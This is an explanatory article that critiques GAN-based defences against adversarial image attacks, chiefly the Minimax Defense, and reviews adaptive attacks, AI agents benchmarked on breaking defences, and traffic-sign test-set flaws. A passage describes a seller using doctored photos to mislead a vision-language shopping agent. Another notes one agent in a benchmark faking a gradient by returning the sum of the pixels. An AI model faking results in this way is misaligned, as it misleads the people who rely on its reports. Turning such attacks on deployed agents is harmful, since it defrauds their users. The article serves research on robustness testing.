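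Certification usually requires a network designed for it. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best uncertified defences often had far higher estimated robustness than certified ones, and Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that certified defences still performed worse than adversarial training. A certificate also covers only the images checked and the kind of change the budget describes, so the MNIST result does not guarantee the correct answer for a new digit or a rotated test digit.

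## Do the Minimax Defense's results show that it is robust?

Lindqvist and Izmailov report that their system is almost as accurate under the CW and DeepFool attacks as an ordinary classifier is on clean images. Their main explanation is that current attacks depend on gradient descent, while a GAN's discriminator learns through a minimax game. This explanation confuses the weight gradient, which is used in training, with the input gradient of the finished network, which is used in an attack.

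### Does minimax training remove the input gradient?

An attacker needs only the finished weights and the image to compute the input gradient, so the same weights would be equally easy to attack whether they came from a minimax game or any other method.

GAN training also needs a useful input gradient from the discriminator, because the generator learns from how the discriminator's output changes with each pixel. The gradient might fade by the end of training, but that would be gradient masking, and Lindqvist and Izmailov write that their defence does not use it.

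Other researchers have attacked discriminators through this gradient. *Rob-GAN* does so with PGD at every training step. Its discriminator trained on PGD examples as well as in a GAN, but its final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 57.43% under PGD with a budget of 0.04 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1 (0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale).

In *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019) perturbed generated images along the discriminator's input gradient and penalised the discriminator for any change in its output. On CIFAR-10 with the original GAN loss, the penalty improved a standard measure of image quality from 34.25 to 24.06 (lower is better). This suggests that minimax training alone had left the discriminator sensitive to small perturbations. The evidence is indirect, since their discriminators did not sort images into classes.

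### What the cited theorem says

For the claim that minimax training reaches weights that gradient descent cannot, Lindqvist and Izmailov cite Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*. That paper compares two ways of training both players in a game. In gradient descent/ascent, the players move at the same time, one down its gradient and the other up. The optimistic version doubles the current gradient and subtracts the previous one. For the player who lowers $f$, the rule is

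$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - 2\alpha\nabla_\theta f(\theta_t,\phi_t) + \alpha\nabla_\theta f(\theta_{t-1},\phi_{t-1}).$$

Both are gradient methods. Each stops moving where the gradients of both players are zero, and such a point is stable if small displacements from it do not grow. For smooth functions and small enough steps, Daskalakis and Panageas proved that

$$\text{local saddle points} \subset \text{stable points of descent/ascent} \subset \text{stable points of the optimistic version}.$$

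At a local saddle point, neither player can gain by making a small move alone. The result that local saddle points are stable under gradient descent/ascent requires a technical condition, which the game $f = \theta\phi$ violates. In that game, simultaneous steps push the players away from the saddle point. Daskalakis and Panageas also proved that descent/ascent avoids unstable points from almost every starting point.

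The theorem shows that gradient training can settle at local saddle points, but also at other points. Lindqvist and Izmailov summarise it more negatively, saying that gradient methods fail to converge to local minimax solutions.

Stable points of the game that are not local saddle points come closest to supporting the defence. Take the game $f = -\theta^2/2 + 2\theta\phi - \phi^2$, in which the classifier adjusts $\theta$ to lower $f$ and the generator adjusts $\phi$ to raise it. If the generator stays at $\phi = 0$, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves $\theta$ away from zero by 10% per step. If both players move, the pair spirals in towards $(0,0)$, and its distance shrinks by about 4% per step on average. So a game can hold a classifier at weights that it would leave if the generator stopped learning. At a local saddle point, however, the classifier's weights are already a local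 minimum of its loss against that generator, so ordinary gradient descent could settle there too.

The theorem does not compare either kind of point with the weights of a classifier trained alone on fixed images, the comparison Lindqvist and Izmailov need. It also assumes that $f$ is twice differentiable and that both players use the same step size, but the Minimax Defense uses max-pooling layers and different optimisers for its two networks.

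Even a theorem without these limits would not show that the defence is robust. The theorem describes where training stops in the space of the weights $\theta$ and $\phi$. It has no variable for the pixels, so it implies nothing about the size or direction of the input gradient, or about how far an image is from the decision boundary.

### Are the redrawn images harder to attack?

The argument about reshaping the data is separate and more relevant, because redrawing an image does change the function that the attacker faces. Lindqvist and Izmailov want the generator to move the classes further apart. But the attacker alters the original image, so robustness depends on how much that image must be altered before the system's answer changes.

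In the earlier example, each image is one number, the true boundary between 3s and 7s is at 5, and an ordinary classifier wrongly puts it at 6. Suppose a generator redraws everything below 6 as 2 and everything above 6 as 9. The redrawn classes are seven units apart, but an attacker can still change the answer for a 7 at 6.2 by moving it just over 0.2. A smoother generator that rises from 2 to 9 between 5.5 and 6.5 also multiplies every change in that range by seven, so the wider gap gives no extra protection. The generator would help only if it moved the switching point closer to 5.

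DeepFool estimates the distance from an image to the decision boundary, so Lindqvist and Izmailov could have tested their idea by comparing this distance with and without the generator. Instead they show redrawn images, which demonstrate that the images have changed but not that they are harder to attack. The AutoGAN experiments suggest that they are not, since an ordinary classifier trained on redrawn digits was only 1% accurate under FGSM at a budget of 0.3.

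The premise that gaps in the data cause adversarial examples is also uncertain. Adversarial examples transfer between very different classifiers, but this could happen without any gaps if the classifiers learn similar rules from the same images and so share mistakes. Lindqvist later questioned a related idea in the 2021 paper on Target Training, suggesting that adversarial training may work by steering attacks towards harmless images rather than by filling sparse regions.

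### Which network did the attacks target?

CW and DeepFool set no limit on the size of a perturbation, and they reduced the ordinary MNIST classifier's accuracy to about 1%. If they had worked equally well on the complete defended system, its accuracy would also have been near zero, and any robustness would have meant that the attacks needed larger perturbations.

Yet the reported accuracy under DeepFool was 98.87%, or 113 errors on 10,000 test digits. The ordinary classifier made 107 errors on clean digits. DeepFool therefore seems to have caused almost no errors at all. Lindqvist and Izmailov describe the attacks as white-box but do not specify the network on which they computed them. There are at least three possibilities:

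| Network used to compute the attacks | Why accuracy stayed high | What the result would measure |
|---|---|---|
| The undefended classifier | The examples did not transfer | Resistance to weak transfer attacks |
| The complete system | The attack failed to find errors that exist | A fault in the attack, or gradient masking |
| The defended network before it adds the "Real" and "Fake" probabilities | The attack switched between two labels for the same class | Almost nothing about errors between classes |

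**Attacks on the undefended classifier.** A smallest-change attack stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, so the generator can easily undo it by redrawing the image. In the two-pixel example, DeepFool changes $(0.6, 0.4)$ to $(0.498, 0.502)$, and the score under weights $(1,-1)$ falls from 0.2 to −0.004. If the generator redraws the first pixel as 0.503, about one brightness step higher, the score rises to 0.001 and the classification is correct again. FGSM with a budget of 0.15 produces $(0.45, 0.55)$, with a score of −0.1, and undoing that takes a change about 25 times as large. A generator trained on ordinary digits is more likely to restore a 3 that still looks like a 3 than to push it further into the wrong class.

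In the 2020 paper on Target Training, Lindqvist found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 without redrawing. Accuracy on examples transferred from an undefended network was 74.8% for DeepFool and 69.9% for CW at confidence 0, but 34.7% for CW at confidence 40, which moves images well past the boundary. A network can therefore have high accuracy on transferred DeepFool examples and still be easy to fool with larger changes.

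If CW and DeepFool failed against the complete system with no distance limit, that would be one of the standard warning signs, because an unlimited attack should succeed on every image. It would also contradict the claim that the defence does not mask gradients, because with usable gradients these attacks should have found the adversarial examples that must exist.

**Attacks on the doubled labels.** Target Training gives the best evidence for this possibility, since it also uses two labels per class and adds their probabilities at the end. For one handwritten 3, Lindqvist reports that the CW attack changed the probability of the original label from 0.776 to 0.492 and that of its duplicate from 0.224 to 0.508. The attack succeeded by its own criterion because the most probable label changed, but both labels mean 3 and their probabilities still summed to 1.

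Lindqvist intended this effect and presented it as how Target Training defends against attacks. An attacker who knows about the sum can avoid the effect by searching for an image that gives another class the highest total. In the 2021 paper, Lindqvist attacked the complete classifier and then a copy without the final summing layer, and tested the resulting images on the complete classifier both times.

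Target Training's accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%):

| Attack | Attack library | Computed on the complete classifier | Computed without the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW, $L_2$, confidence 0 | CleverHans | 84.8 | 84.7 |
| CW, $L_2$, confidence 40 | CleverHans | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| DeepFool | CleverHans | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| CW, $L_\infty$ | IBM's ART | 21.3 | 84.2 |
| PGD | IBM's ART | 7.1 | 76.3 |
| FGSM | IBM's ART | 72.0 | 72.1 |

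Including the sum lowered accuracy under PGD by 69 points and under the $L_\infty$ version of CW by 63 points. It made almost no difference to accuracy under the three CleverHans attacks, probably because they work on logits and the sum comes after the softmax layer. The CleverHans attacks may therefore have bypassed the sum in both tests. FGSM was the only ART attack under which accuracy did not change. It takes a single step, and the classifier had trained on FGSM examples.

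The Minimax Defense has the same doubled labels and final sum, and Lindqvist and Izmailov used the same version of CleverHans for all their reported attacks. This makes the doubled labels the most plausible explanation for the high scores, whether or not the attacks also went through the generator. The explanation isn't certain, because the two labels in Target Training come from identical images, while "Real" and "Fake" come from originals and redrawn versions. But the better the generator imitates the originals, the harder the two labels are to tell apart, and the more easily an attack can switch between them.

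### What did the experiments leave out?

The most important omission is PGD. Lindqvist and Izmailov list it among the leading attacks but do not report a result for it. They also announce a test with JSMA, an attack that changes a few influential pixels, but give no result. The only attack they ran with a fixed budget was the one-step FGSM.

The Minimax Defense paper includes no attack designed for its own defence. Its authors knew that this mattered, because they declined to use MagNet as a full baseline on the grounds that a small change to the CW attack had broken it. They also call MagNet the closest defence to theirs.

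The main results for FGSM on MNIST use a budget of 0.1, although 0.3 is usual. The comparison with MagNet includes 0.3, and the Minimax Defense was 86.72% accurate at that budget. Under white-box FGSM at the same budget, Wang and Yu's PGD-trained network was 95.46% accurate and their jointly trained network was 94.66% accurate. The networks differ, but the Minimax Defense shows no advantage over these methods even against a one-step attack.

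The complete system's clean accuracy is also missing. On CIFAR-10, the system was 76.79% accurate under FGSM and 76.61% under DeepFool, two very different attacks. Possibly neither attack had much effect, and redrawing alone reduced accuracy from the ordinary classifier's 83.14% to about 77%. The clean accuracy would show whether this is right.

Some of the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign systems were trained on the same type of attack used to test them. Lindqvist and Izmailov themselves write that adversarial training works only against the attack that produced the training examples. An attacker can use a different one, so these results do not support a general claim of robustness.

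The abstract also reports only the more favourable CW result for each dataset, the one with the higher accuracy. This is at confidence 0 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and confidence 40 for traffic signs. An attacker would choose the setting with the lower accuracy, which gives 97.50% on MNIST, 69.73% on CIFAR-10 and 93.66% on traffic signs.

### Do the reported numbers agree?

The paper gives two accuracies for FGSM on MNIST at a budget of 0.1, 97.01% (299 errors in 10,000 images) and 98.52% (148 errors). The higher figure is from the comparison with MagNet, where accuracy is also 98.52% at budgets of 0.01 and 0.2. Raising the budget twentyfold should cause at least a few more errors, so the attack probably did not work properly over that range. At 0.3, the number of errors jumps to 1,328.

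If 98.52% were the system's clean accuracy, the 98.87% under DeepFool would mean that the attack had made it more accurate. The figures may come from separately trained copies or different test set-ups, but Lindqvist and Izmailov do not mention either.

The paper lists 20 outputs for the traffic-sign discriminator and appears to misplace a logarithm in the loss. These are probably writing errors and need not affect the accuracies, but together they leave a reader unsure exactly what to implement.

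Lindqvist and Izmailov also believed theirs was the first GAN minimax approach against adversarial attacks. But in 2017, Hamm and Mehra had already trained a classifier in a minimax game against an attack network, and Lee and colleagues had trained one jointly with a generator. Mądry and colleagues had also formulated adversarial training as a minimax problem that year. Wang and Yu's joint training, *Rob-GAN* and GanDef followed by 2019. The Minimax Defense might still be the first to combine a reconstructing generator with two discriminator labels for each of many classes, though AutoGAN had already introduced the basic design for two digits. Being first doesn't affect robustness, but the earlier methods would have been natural baselines.

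### What happened to Lindqvist's later defences?

Target Training's reported robustness depends heavily on the attack. Ordinary PGD through the complete classifier reduced accuracy to 7.1% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on MNIST. Lindqvist attributed this to the small size of the classifiers and expected larger ones to do better. Lindqvist also described an attack that leaves out the summing layer as adaptive, and concluded that Target Training withstands it. But leaving out that part of the defence made the attack much weaker than ordinary PGD, which Target Training did not withstand on CIFAR-10.

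The other measurements also raise doubts about the attacks. The undefended MNIST classifier was 90.7% accurate under both FGSM and 40-step PGD at a stated budget of 0.3. Wang and Yu's undefended network was 23.70% accurate under FGSM and 0% under ten-step PGD at the same budget. On CIFAR-10, Lindqvist's undefended classifier was 84.3% accurate on clean images. Under targeted CW attacks with no distance limit, it was 84.0% accurate at confidence 0 and 85.7% at confidence 40. It is more likely that these attacks did not run as intended than that targeted attacks are weak, which was Lindqvist's conclusion.

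When Lindqvist increased the number of CW iterations from 1,000 to 100,000 in 2020, Target Training's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.6% to 86.2%. This is consistent with an attack that gets better at reaching the duplicate label with more iterations. The 2020 threat model excluded targeted attacks, so it did not cover an attacker who aims directly at a different class and ignores the duplicate.

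In *Symmetry Defense Against CNN Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Lindqvist (2022) moved to a different idea, based on the fact that a convolutional network may classify an image and its mirror image differently. Lindqvist found that when a perturbation fools the network on an image, the network often classifies the mirror image correctly. To defend against an attacker who does not know about the defence, the system therefore transforms each image before classifying it.

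An attacker who knows about the defence could flip the image before computing the perturbation, so the stronger version classifies the image in four forms: unchanged, mirrored, with inverted pixel values, and both mirrored and inverted. *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2023), which extends the idea to a classifier built from decision trees, explains that four forms are enough because any sequence of flips and inversions is equivalent to one of them. For instance, flipping twice restores the original.

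Lindqvist reports that adaptive attacks fail because the network's outputs for symmetric images conflict, which leaves the attack without a consistent loss to follow. This argument is more specific than the one for the Minimax Defense, but conflicting outputs do not rule out an attack. Each of the four versions has an input gradient, so an attacker could add the four losses and follow the gradient of the total. The conflict might make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

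No independent retest of the Minimax Defense, Target Training or the symmetry defence is known, so their true robust accuracy is unknown. But Lindqvist's own PGD result shows that Target Training's robust accuracy is at most 7.1% on CIFAR-10 for the classifier tested.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A researcher could test the Minimax Defense by attacking the generator, the discriminator and the final sum as one function. Let $z$ be the discriminator's logits for the redrawn image $G(x)$. The score for class $k$ is then

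$$s_k(x) = \log\left(e^{z_{\text{Real-}k}} + e^{z_{\text{Fake-}k}}\right).$$

Applying softmax to these $K$ scores gives exactly the class probabilities that the system uses. Standard attacks can therefore treat the scores as ordinary logits, and an attack gains nothing by switching from Fake-3 to Real-3. All the layers work with backpropagation, so an attacker does not need to approximate the gradient.

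The researcher would train several copies on MNIST without adversarial examples and first measure their clean accuracy. The main test would be PGD at a budget of 0.3, with at least 100 steps and several random restarts, followed by AutoAttack. At a budget of 0.5, which allows solid grey images, accuracy should fall to about 11%, the share of the most common digit. If it stayed higher, the researcher would need to fix the attack before trusting its other results.

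Running CW and DeepFool on an ordinary classifier, on the 20 separate labels and on the ten combined scores would then explain the published accuracy. If accuracy stayed near 98% in either of the first two tests but fell to almost zero in the third, the published figures came from attacking the wrong function. Accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack at 0.3 would show whether the defence still has some robustness.

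## What happened when GAN defences met attacks designed for them?

The Minimax Defense, like Defense-GAN, MagNet and APE-GAN, uses a generative model to reconstruct every image before classifying it. No independent retest of the Minimax Defense is known, but researchers have designed attacks for the other three, which all proved much easier to fool than their developers had reported.

### Defense-GAN

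Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a GAN only to learn what ordinary images look like, so the classifier takes no part in the game. They trained a generator on clean images, and it turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into a picture. To classify an image $x$, the system searches for the generated picture closest to it,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2,$$

and gives $G(z^*)$ to the classifier in place of $x$. The search takes $L$ steps of gradient descent from each of $R$ random starting points. The main experiments used 200 steps and ten starting points.

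The generator has learned to make pictures like those in the training set, so the generated picture nearest to an adversarial input should show the same digit without the perturbation. How well this works depends on the search for that picture. With 100 search steps and one starting point, one MNIST classifier labelled only 70.4% of clean digits correctly, compared with 99.7% with 20 starting points. Too many steps reduced accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, from 93.3% with 400 steps to 90.8% with 1,600, because a closer match also reproduces some of the perturbation.

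Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small greyscale images of clothing. They compared Defense-GAN with adversarial training on FGSM examples and with MagNet, which reconstructs images with an autoencoder.

Lowest and highest accuracy of the four classifiers under white-box attack (%):

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Adversarial training |
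|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, 0.3 | 2.2–33.1 | 95.6–98.9 | 8.2–19.1 | 6.0–78.6 |
| MNIST, CW | 3.2–14.1 | 91.6–98.9 | 2.1–3.8 | 1.0–28.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM, 0.3 | 8.2–13.9 | 62.9–89.6 | 8.9–16.8 | 13.6–80.4 |

Without a defence or an attack, the classifiers were 96.2% to 99.7% accurate on MNIST and 74.7% to 93.4% accurate on Fashion-MNIST.

Samangouei and colleagues attributed this resistance partly to the search. To get the input gradient of the whole system, an attacker has to backpropagate through all 200 steps of the search, which makes this the "very long computation" kind of gradient masking. Samangouei and colleagues argued that the computation becomes prohibitive as the number of steps grows.

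Their own transfer tests show that the white-box attacks failed to find many errors. These tests used FGSM examples computed on substitute networks, with the same budget of 0.3 and the same search settings.

Accuracy of Defense-GAN under FGSM (%):

| Classifier | MNIST, white-box | MNIST, transfer | Fashion-MNIST, white-box | Fashion-MNIST, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.8 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 47.9 |
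| B | 95.6 | 88.4 | 62.9 | 37.2 |
| C | 98.9 | 92.2 | 89.6 | 48.7 |
| D | 98.0 | 91.6 | 87.5 | 40.1 |

The transfer columns show the more damaging of two substitutes. In every row, an attacker who had never seen the classifier's weights reduced accuracy more than one who knew the whole system. A white-box attacker could have used the same transferred images, so classifier A's robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is about 48% at most. Samangouei and colleagues point out that a budget of 0.3 makes many clothing pictures hard even for people to recognise. That explains the low accuracy under the transfer attack, but not why accuracy was 40 points higher under the white-box attack.

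The CW attack was also weak. It ran for 100 steps with one fixed value of the constant $c$. Although it had no distance limit, even the undefended classifiers kept up to 14.1% accuracy.

The same attacks worked well against MagNet, which was at most 3.8% accurate on MNIST under the CW attack. MagNet redraws an image in one forward pass, and its gradient is easy to compute. This suggests that Defense-GAN's long search protected it more than the redrawing did in these tests. The generator in the Minimax Defense is an autoencoder, like MagNet, so it has no long search to hinder an attack.

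### Why the attacker has to include the generator

Suppose the two pixels of every ordinary image add up to 1, and a generator $G(z) = (z, 1-z)$ can produce exactly these images. The classifier assigns an image to class A when its score, $3x_1 + x_2 - 2$, is positive. The image $(0.6, 0.4)$ scores 0.2, so it belongs to class A.

Running FGSM against the classifier alone lowers both pixels. With a budget of 0.15 it produces $(0.45, 0.25)$, which scores −0.4 and fools the undefended classifier. Defense-GAN would then replace this with the closest image whose pixels add up to 1. That image is the original, $(0.6, 0.4)$, which the classifier gets right, and it would still be the original with a budget of 0.5.

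An attacker who takes the generator into account can choose $(0.45, 0.55)$ instead. Its pixels already add up to 1, so the search returns it unchanged and the system misclassifies it, even though its score of only −0.1 makes it look like a weaker attack on the classifier. The defence has some effect in this example, since the attacker needs a budget above 0.1 instead of 0.05, but a test that ignored the generator would greatly exaggerate that effect.

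Samangouei and colleagues also proposed treating an image as suspicious if it is far from the nearest generated image. The image $(0.45, 0.55)$ would pass this check because its distance is zero.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that Defense-GAN's generator could produce digits very close to an original that the classifier nevertheless labelled differently. A perfect search would have returned these digits unchanged, but Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and sometimes returned a different picture, which spoiled the attack by accident. They therefore ran a second attack using BPDA, their method for approximating gradients, which succeeded on 45% of digits and left an accuracy of 55%. Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients in their study that they broke only partially.

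They list the budget as 0.005 in the $L_2$ norm. This figure must be adjusted for the number of pixels, because a perturbation with a total length of 0.005 could change a single pixel by little more than one brightness step.

In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues describe an attack that searches for two generator inputs that produce pictures close in the $L_2$ norm but labelled differently by the classifier. Both pictures come from the generator, so projecting them onto its output gives no protection. The attack lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%. They then used adversarial training to train the classifier against this search over the generator's inputs, so the generator was still useful as a source of training examples even though it had failed as a filter.

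### MagNet and APE-GAN

Meng and Chen introduced MagNet in 2017. It can hold several autoencoders and choose one at random for each image. They claimed that it protects against an attacker who knows its design but not its weights, so the low white-box accuracies in the table above do not contradict their claim.

Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested MagNet against the weaker attacker, who does not know the autoencoders' weights. They trained their own autoencoders as stand-ins and computed adversarial examples that transferred to the real system. Almost every attack succeeded, with $L_2$ changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended network, so keeping the weights secret gave little protection.

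In *APE-GAN*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) trained a generator to turn FGSM examples back into the clean originals. Its loss combines the pixel-by-pixel difference between the output and the original with a term from a discriminator that tries to tell restored images from clean ones. At test time, every image passes through the generator once before it reaches the classifier.

Error rates reported for APE-GAN (%):

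| Attack | MNIST, classifier alone | MNIST, with APE-GAN | CIFAR-10, classifier alone | CIFAR-10, with APE-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10) | 96.3 | 2.8 | 77.8 | 26.4 |
| DeepFool | 97.1 | 2.2 | 98.3 | 19.2 |
| CW, $L_2$ | 100.0 | 1.5 | 100.0 | 30.5 |
| CW, $L_0$ | 100.0 | 27.0 | 100.0 | 46.9 |
| JSMA | 97.8 | 38.6 | 94.1 | 38.3 |

The generator slightly raised the error rate on clean images for the classifiers used in the FGSM tests, from 0.8% to 1.2% on MNIST and from 9.9% to 10.3% on CIFAR-10.

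Shen and colleagues call their threat model white-box, but they define this as complete access to the target model, meaning the classifier, and their attacks did not account for the generator. The attacks resemble the one in the two-pixel example that the search undid completely. DeepFool and the $L_2$ version of CW, which make the smallest changes, did the least damage on MNIST, while JSMA and the $L_0$ version of CW, which change fewer pixels by larger amounts, did the most.

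Shen and colleagues warn against saving the altered images as ordinary picture files, because rounding each pixel value to one of 256 levels seriously degrades them. An attack that rounding weakens is unlikely to survive a neural network that regenerates the whole image.

Shen and colleagues released the code for their defence, APE-GAN, and invited others to break it. Carlini and Wagner included it in their 2017 retest and found that it also failed once the attack took the generator into account. The attack again needed only a modest increase in distortion.

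### Adaptive attacks that fall short

By 2020, many developers were testing their defences with their own adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen such defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them. One was k-winners-take-all, whose accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and below 1% under an attack designed for it.

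The thirteen defences were chosen as teaching examples, so the result does not show what share of all defences would fail. But it shows that an "adaptive attack" reported in a paper is not necessarily a strong test, because the developers had often attacked only part of their defence or stopped at the first attack that failed. Lindqvist's adaptive test of Target Training also attacked only part of the defence, since it left out the summing layer.

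Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack strategy worked on all thirteen defences. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that each defence needs an attack tuned to it by hand.

This makes retesting laborious, and researchers have little incentive to do it for one defence at a time. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They add that researchers do not usually regard breaking one defence as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to cover eight to thirteen at once. A little-known defence may therefore go unbroken only because nobody has tried to break it, and this weak incentive is a likely reason that the Minimax Defense has not been retested.

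### How defenders have replied

Some developers accepted the criticism and tried to restore the gradients. Wang, Jin and colleagues did this by adding adversarial training to ATGAN. Useful gradients make standard attacks more informative, but adversarial training itself also makes a classifier more robust. To find out what the GAN contributes, a researcher would have to compare ATGAN with the same classifier after adversarial training alone, and attack the generator and classifier together.

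Others argue that the white-box attacker is unrealistic. An outsider may be able to copy a public classifier without knowing how its operator preprocesses images. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a case where this is plausible in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. An AI agent looks at a web-shop page and picks one of five products. A seller uploads a doctored photo to make the agent choose the wrong product. The agent runs on a publicly available vision-language model, so the seller can compute the perturbation on a copy.

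The main defence adds random noise to the page and then removes it with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noise into images. Lin and colleagues measured how often the agent chose the right product on 60 pages attacked with a clearly visible $L_\infty$ budget of 64/255. They then attacked the same pages through the defence, averaging over its random noise and using BPDA where the defence was not differentiable.

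Accuracy of the shopping agent (%):

| Defence | Attacker does not know the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion purifier with more noise | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| JPEG compression | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise alone | 39.6 | 12.1 |

The purifier lost 30 points once the attacker knew about it, and JPEG compression lost most of its benefit. More noise helped a great deal but increased the loss of clean accuracy from 3.0 to 5.3 points. These figures are imprecise because there were so few pages. The 95% interval for the purifier's 57.5% runs from 45% to 70%. Lin and colleagues also regard the adaptive results as upper bounds, because the attack must pass its gradient through a long, random computation.

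The table partly supports the argument for weaker attackers, since 87.5% is the relevant figure for a seller who has never heard of the purifier. But a seller can do better by guessing the type of defence, without knowing the exact one. In another test, the agent answered questions about photographs containing text, and the defence compressed each photograph as a JPEG at quality 20. Accuracy was 70.6% under a set of attacks with hardened perturbations prepared for qualities from 60 to 95. It fell to 58.5% when Lin and colleagues added a perturbation prepared for qualities from 10 to 95.

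### Can AI agents do the retesting?

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper about defences for language models, describes how image researchers came to split adaptive attacks into two steps. A person writes code for the particular defence, then an algorithm that needs little compute, such as PGD, finds the adversarial examples. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how much of the person's work an AI agent can do.

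To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues narrowed more than 600,000 research papers down to 211 that described sufficiently different defences and came with code. They could run the code from only 46 of these papers, mostly because of outdated software or missing instructions. The 46 papers gave them 51 working defences. They added 24 more from a self-study course that implements published ideas in short, clean code.

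The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions within a standard budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet or 0.3 for MNIST. An attack succeeds if it lowers accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy. Some defences may be robust enough to pass, so a perfect score may be impossible for the agent. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues would narrowly pass, since Croce and Hein measured its accuracy at 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack.

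General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works in four stages. It gets the defence to run, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM and extends the attack to many steps. The best model on the research code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences respectively, a final success rate of about 21%.

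Some of the failures were programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Other failures came from the defences themselves. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found a way round it. In one case the agent made up a gradient by returning the sum of the pixels. Giving the agent the paper that described the defence did not help, and even giving it an earlier paper explaining how to break the defence made no significant difference.

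The clean course code was much easier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the research ones. In the version of *AutoAdvExBench* published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores:

| Agent | Course defences broken (%) | Research defences broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Several agents combined | 87 | 37 |

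The gain was far larger on research code than on course code, so progress on the course exercises would have been a poor guide to progress on real defences. These scores are from 2025 models, and current agents would very likely do better. Carlini and colleagues caution that succeeding on the benchmark does not definitively break a defence, because their copy may differ from the original or use worse settings.

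The cost was already low in early 2025, between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence depending on the model. At that price, researchers could afford to test obscure defences that would not justify a paper of their own. *Claudini* (March 2026) reported that AI agents had devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It proposed such automated research as the minimum test for any new defence.

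## What do results on traffic-sign images say about real signs?

Lindqvist and Izmailov reported about 94% accuracy on images of German traffic signs under the CW and DeepFool attacks. The attacks changed stored image files rather than physical signs, so the figure doesn't measure how well a car would recognise altered signs on the road.

### A test set of 421 signs

The German benchmark's 12,630 test images show only 421 physical signs, with 30 images of each. The Institut für Neuroinformatik, which hosts the benchmark, confirms that no sign appears in more than one set of 30. Each set comes from a single drive past the sign, so its images share the same weather, damage and surroundings. Stallkamp and colleagues found that one sign caused more than 15% of the winning system's errors. The system misread the images in which overexposure had mostly erased the sign's yellow centre.

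Accuracies are therefore less precise than they would be if the 12,630 images were independent. With independent images, an accuracy of 94% would have a 95% margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. If the classifier always got all 30 images of a sign right or all 30 wrong, the margin would be 2.3 points. The real margin is probably between these two values.

The classes also differ in size. Speed-limit signs make up a third of the images, while a class needed only nine physical signs to be included. About a quarter of the signs went into the test set, so a class that small would have about two test signs, or 60 images. A classifier that never recognised the class would lose only half a percentage point of overall accuracy. One early system was 96.14% accurate overall but 87.50% on signs that end a restriction.

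For this reason, *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) uses the macro F1 score, which gives every class equal weight. Lindqvist and Izmailov report only overall accuracy, so their defence could fail badly on a rare kind of sign without lowering the published figure much.

### Why a random validation split flatters a model

Developers often set aside some training images to check a model before the final test. If they choose these images at random, images of the same physical sign end up in both the training and validation sets. With an 80/20 split, each validation image has on average 23 other images of the same sign in the training set. The classifier can then label the image correctly by memorising that sign's scratches and background. Suppose it correctly labels 99% of new images of familiar signs but only 93% of images of unfamiliar ones. The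 random split would give an accuracy of about 99%, but the 93% figure is more relevant to a car on a new road, where the signs are unfamiliar.

Splitting by sign is easy because, according to BYU-Idaho's copy of the dataset notes, each training file's name begins with a number that identifies the physical sign within its class. The sizes of published splits hint at how researchers made them. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* uses 26,640 training images, enough for exactly 888 signs at 30 images each. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* uses 7,842 evaluation images, enough for 261 signs with 12 images left over, so at least one sign must have images on both sides of the split.

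A random split can also exaggerate robustness. Liu and Hsieh found that a PGD-trained network resisted attacks much better on its CIFAR-10 training images than on test images. A validation image that is nearly identical to a training image would probably share some of that extra resistance.

### What happens at 32 by 32 pixels

The signs in the benchmark range from 15 by 15 to 222 by 193 pixels. Lindqvist and Izmailov rescaled all the images to 32 by 32, so each pixel of the largest sign combines about 42 original ones, and the smallest sign's 225 pixels become 1,024. Stallkamp and colleagues warn that rescaling discards information from large images and adds artefacts to small ones.

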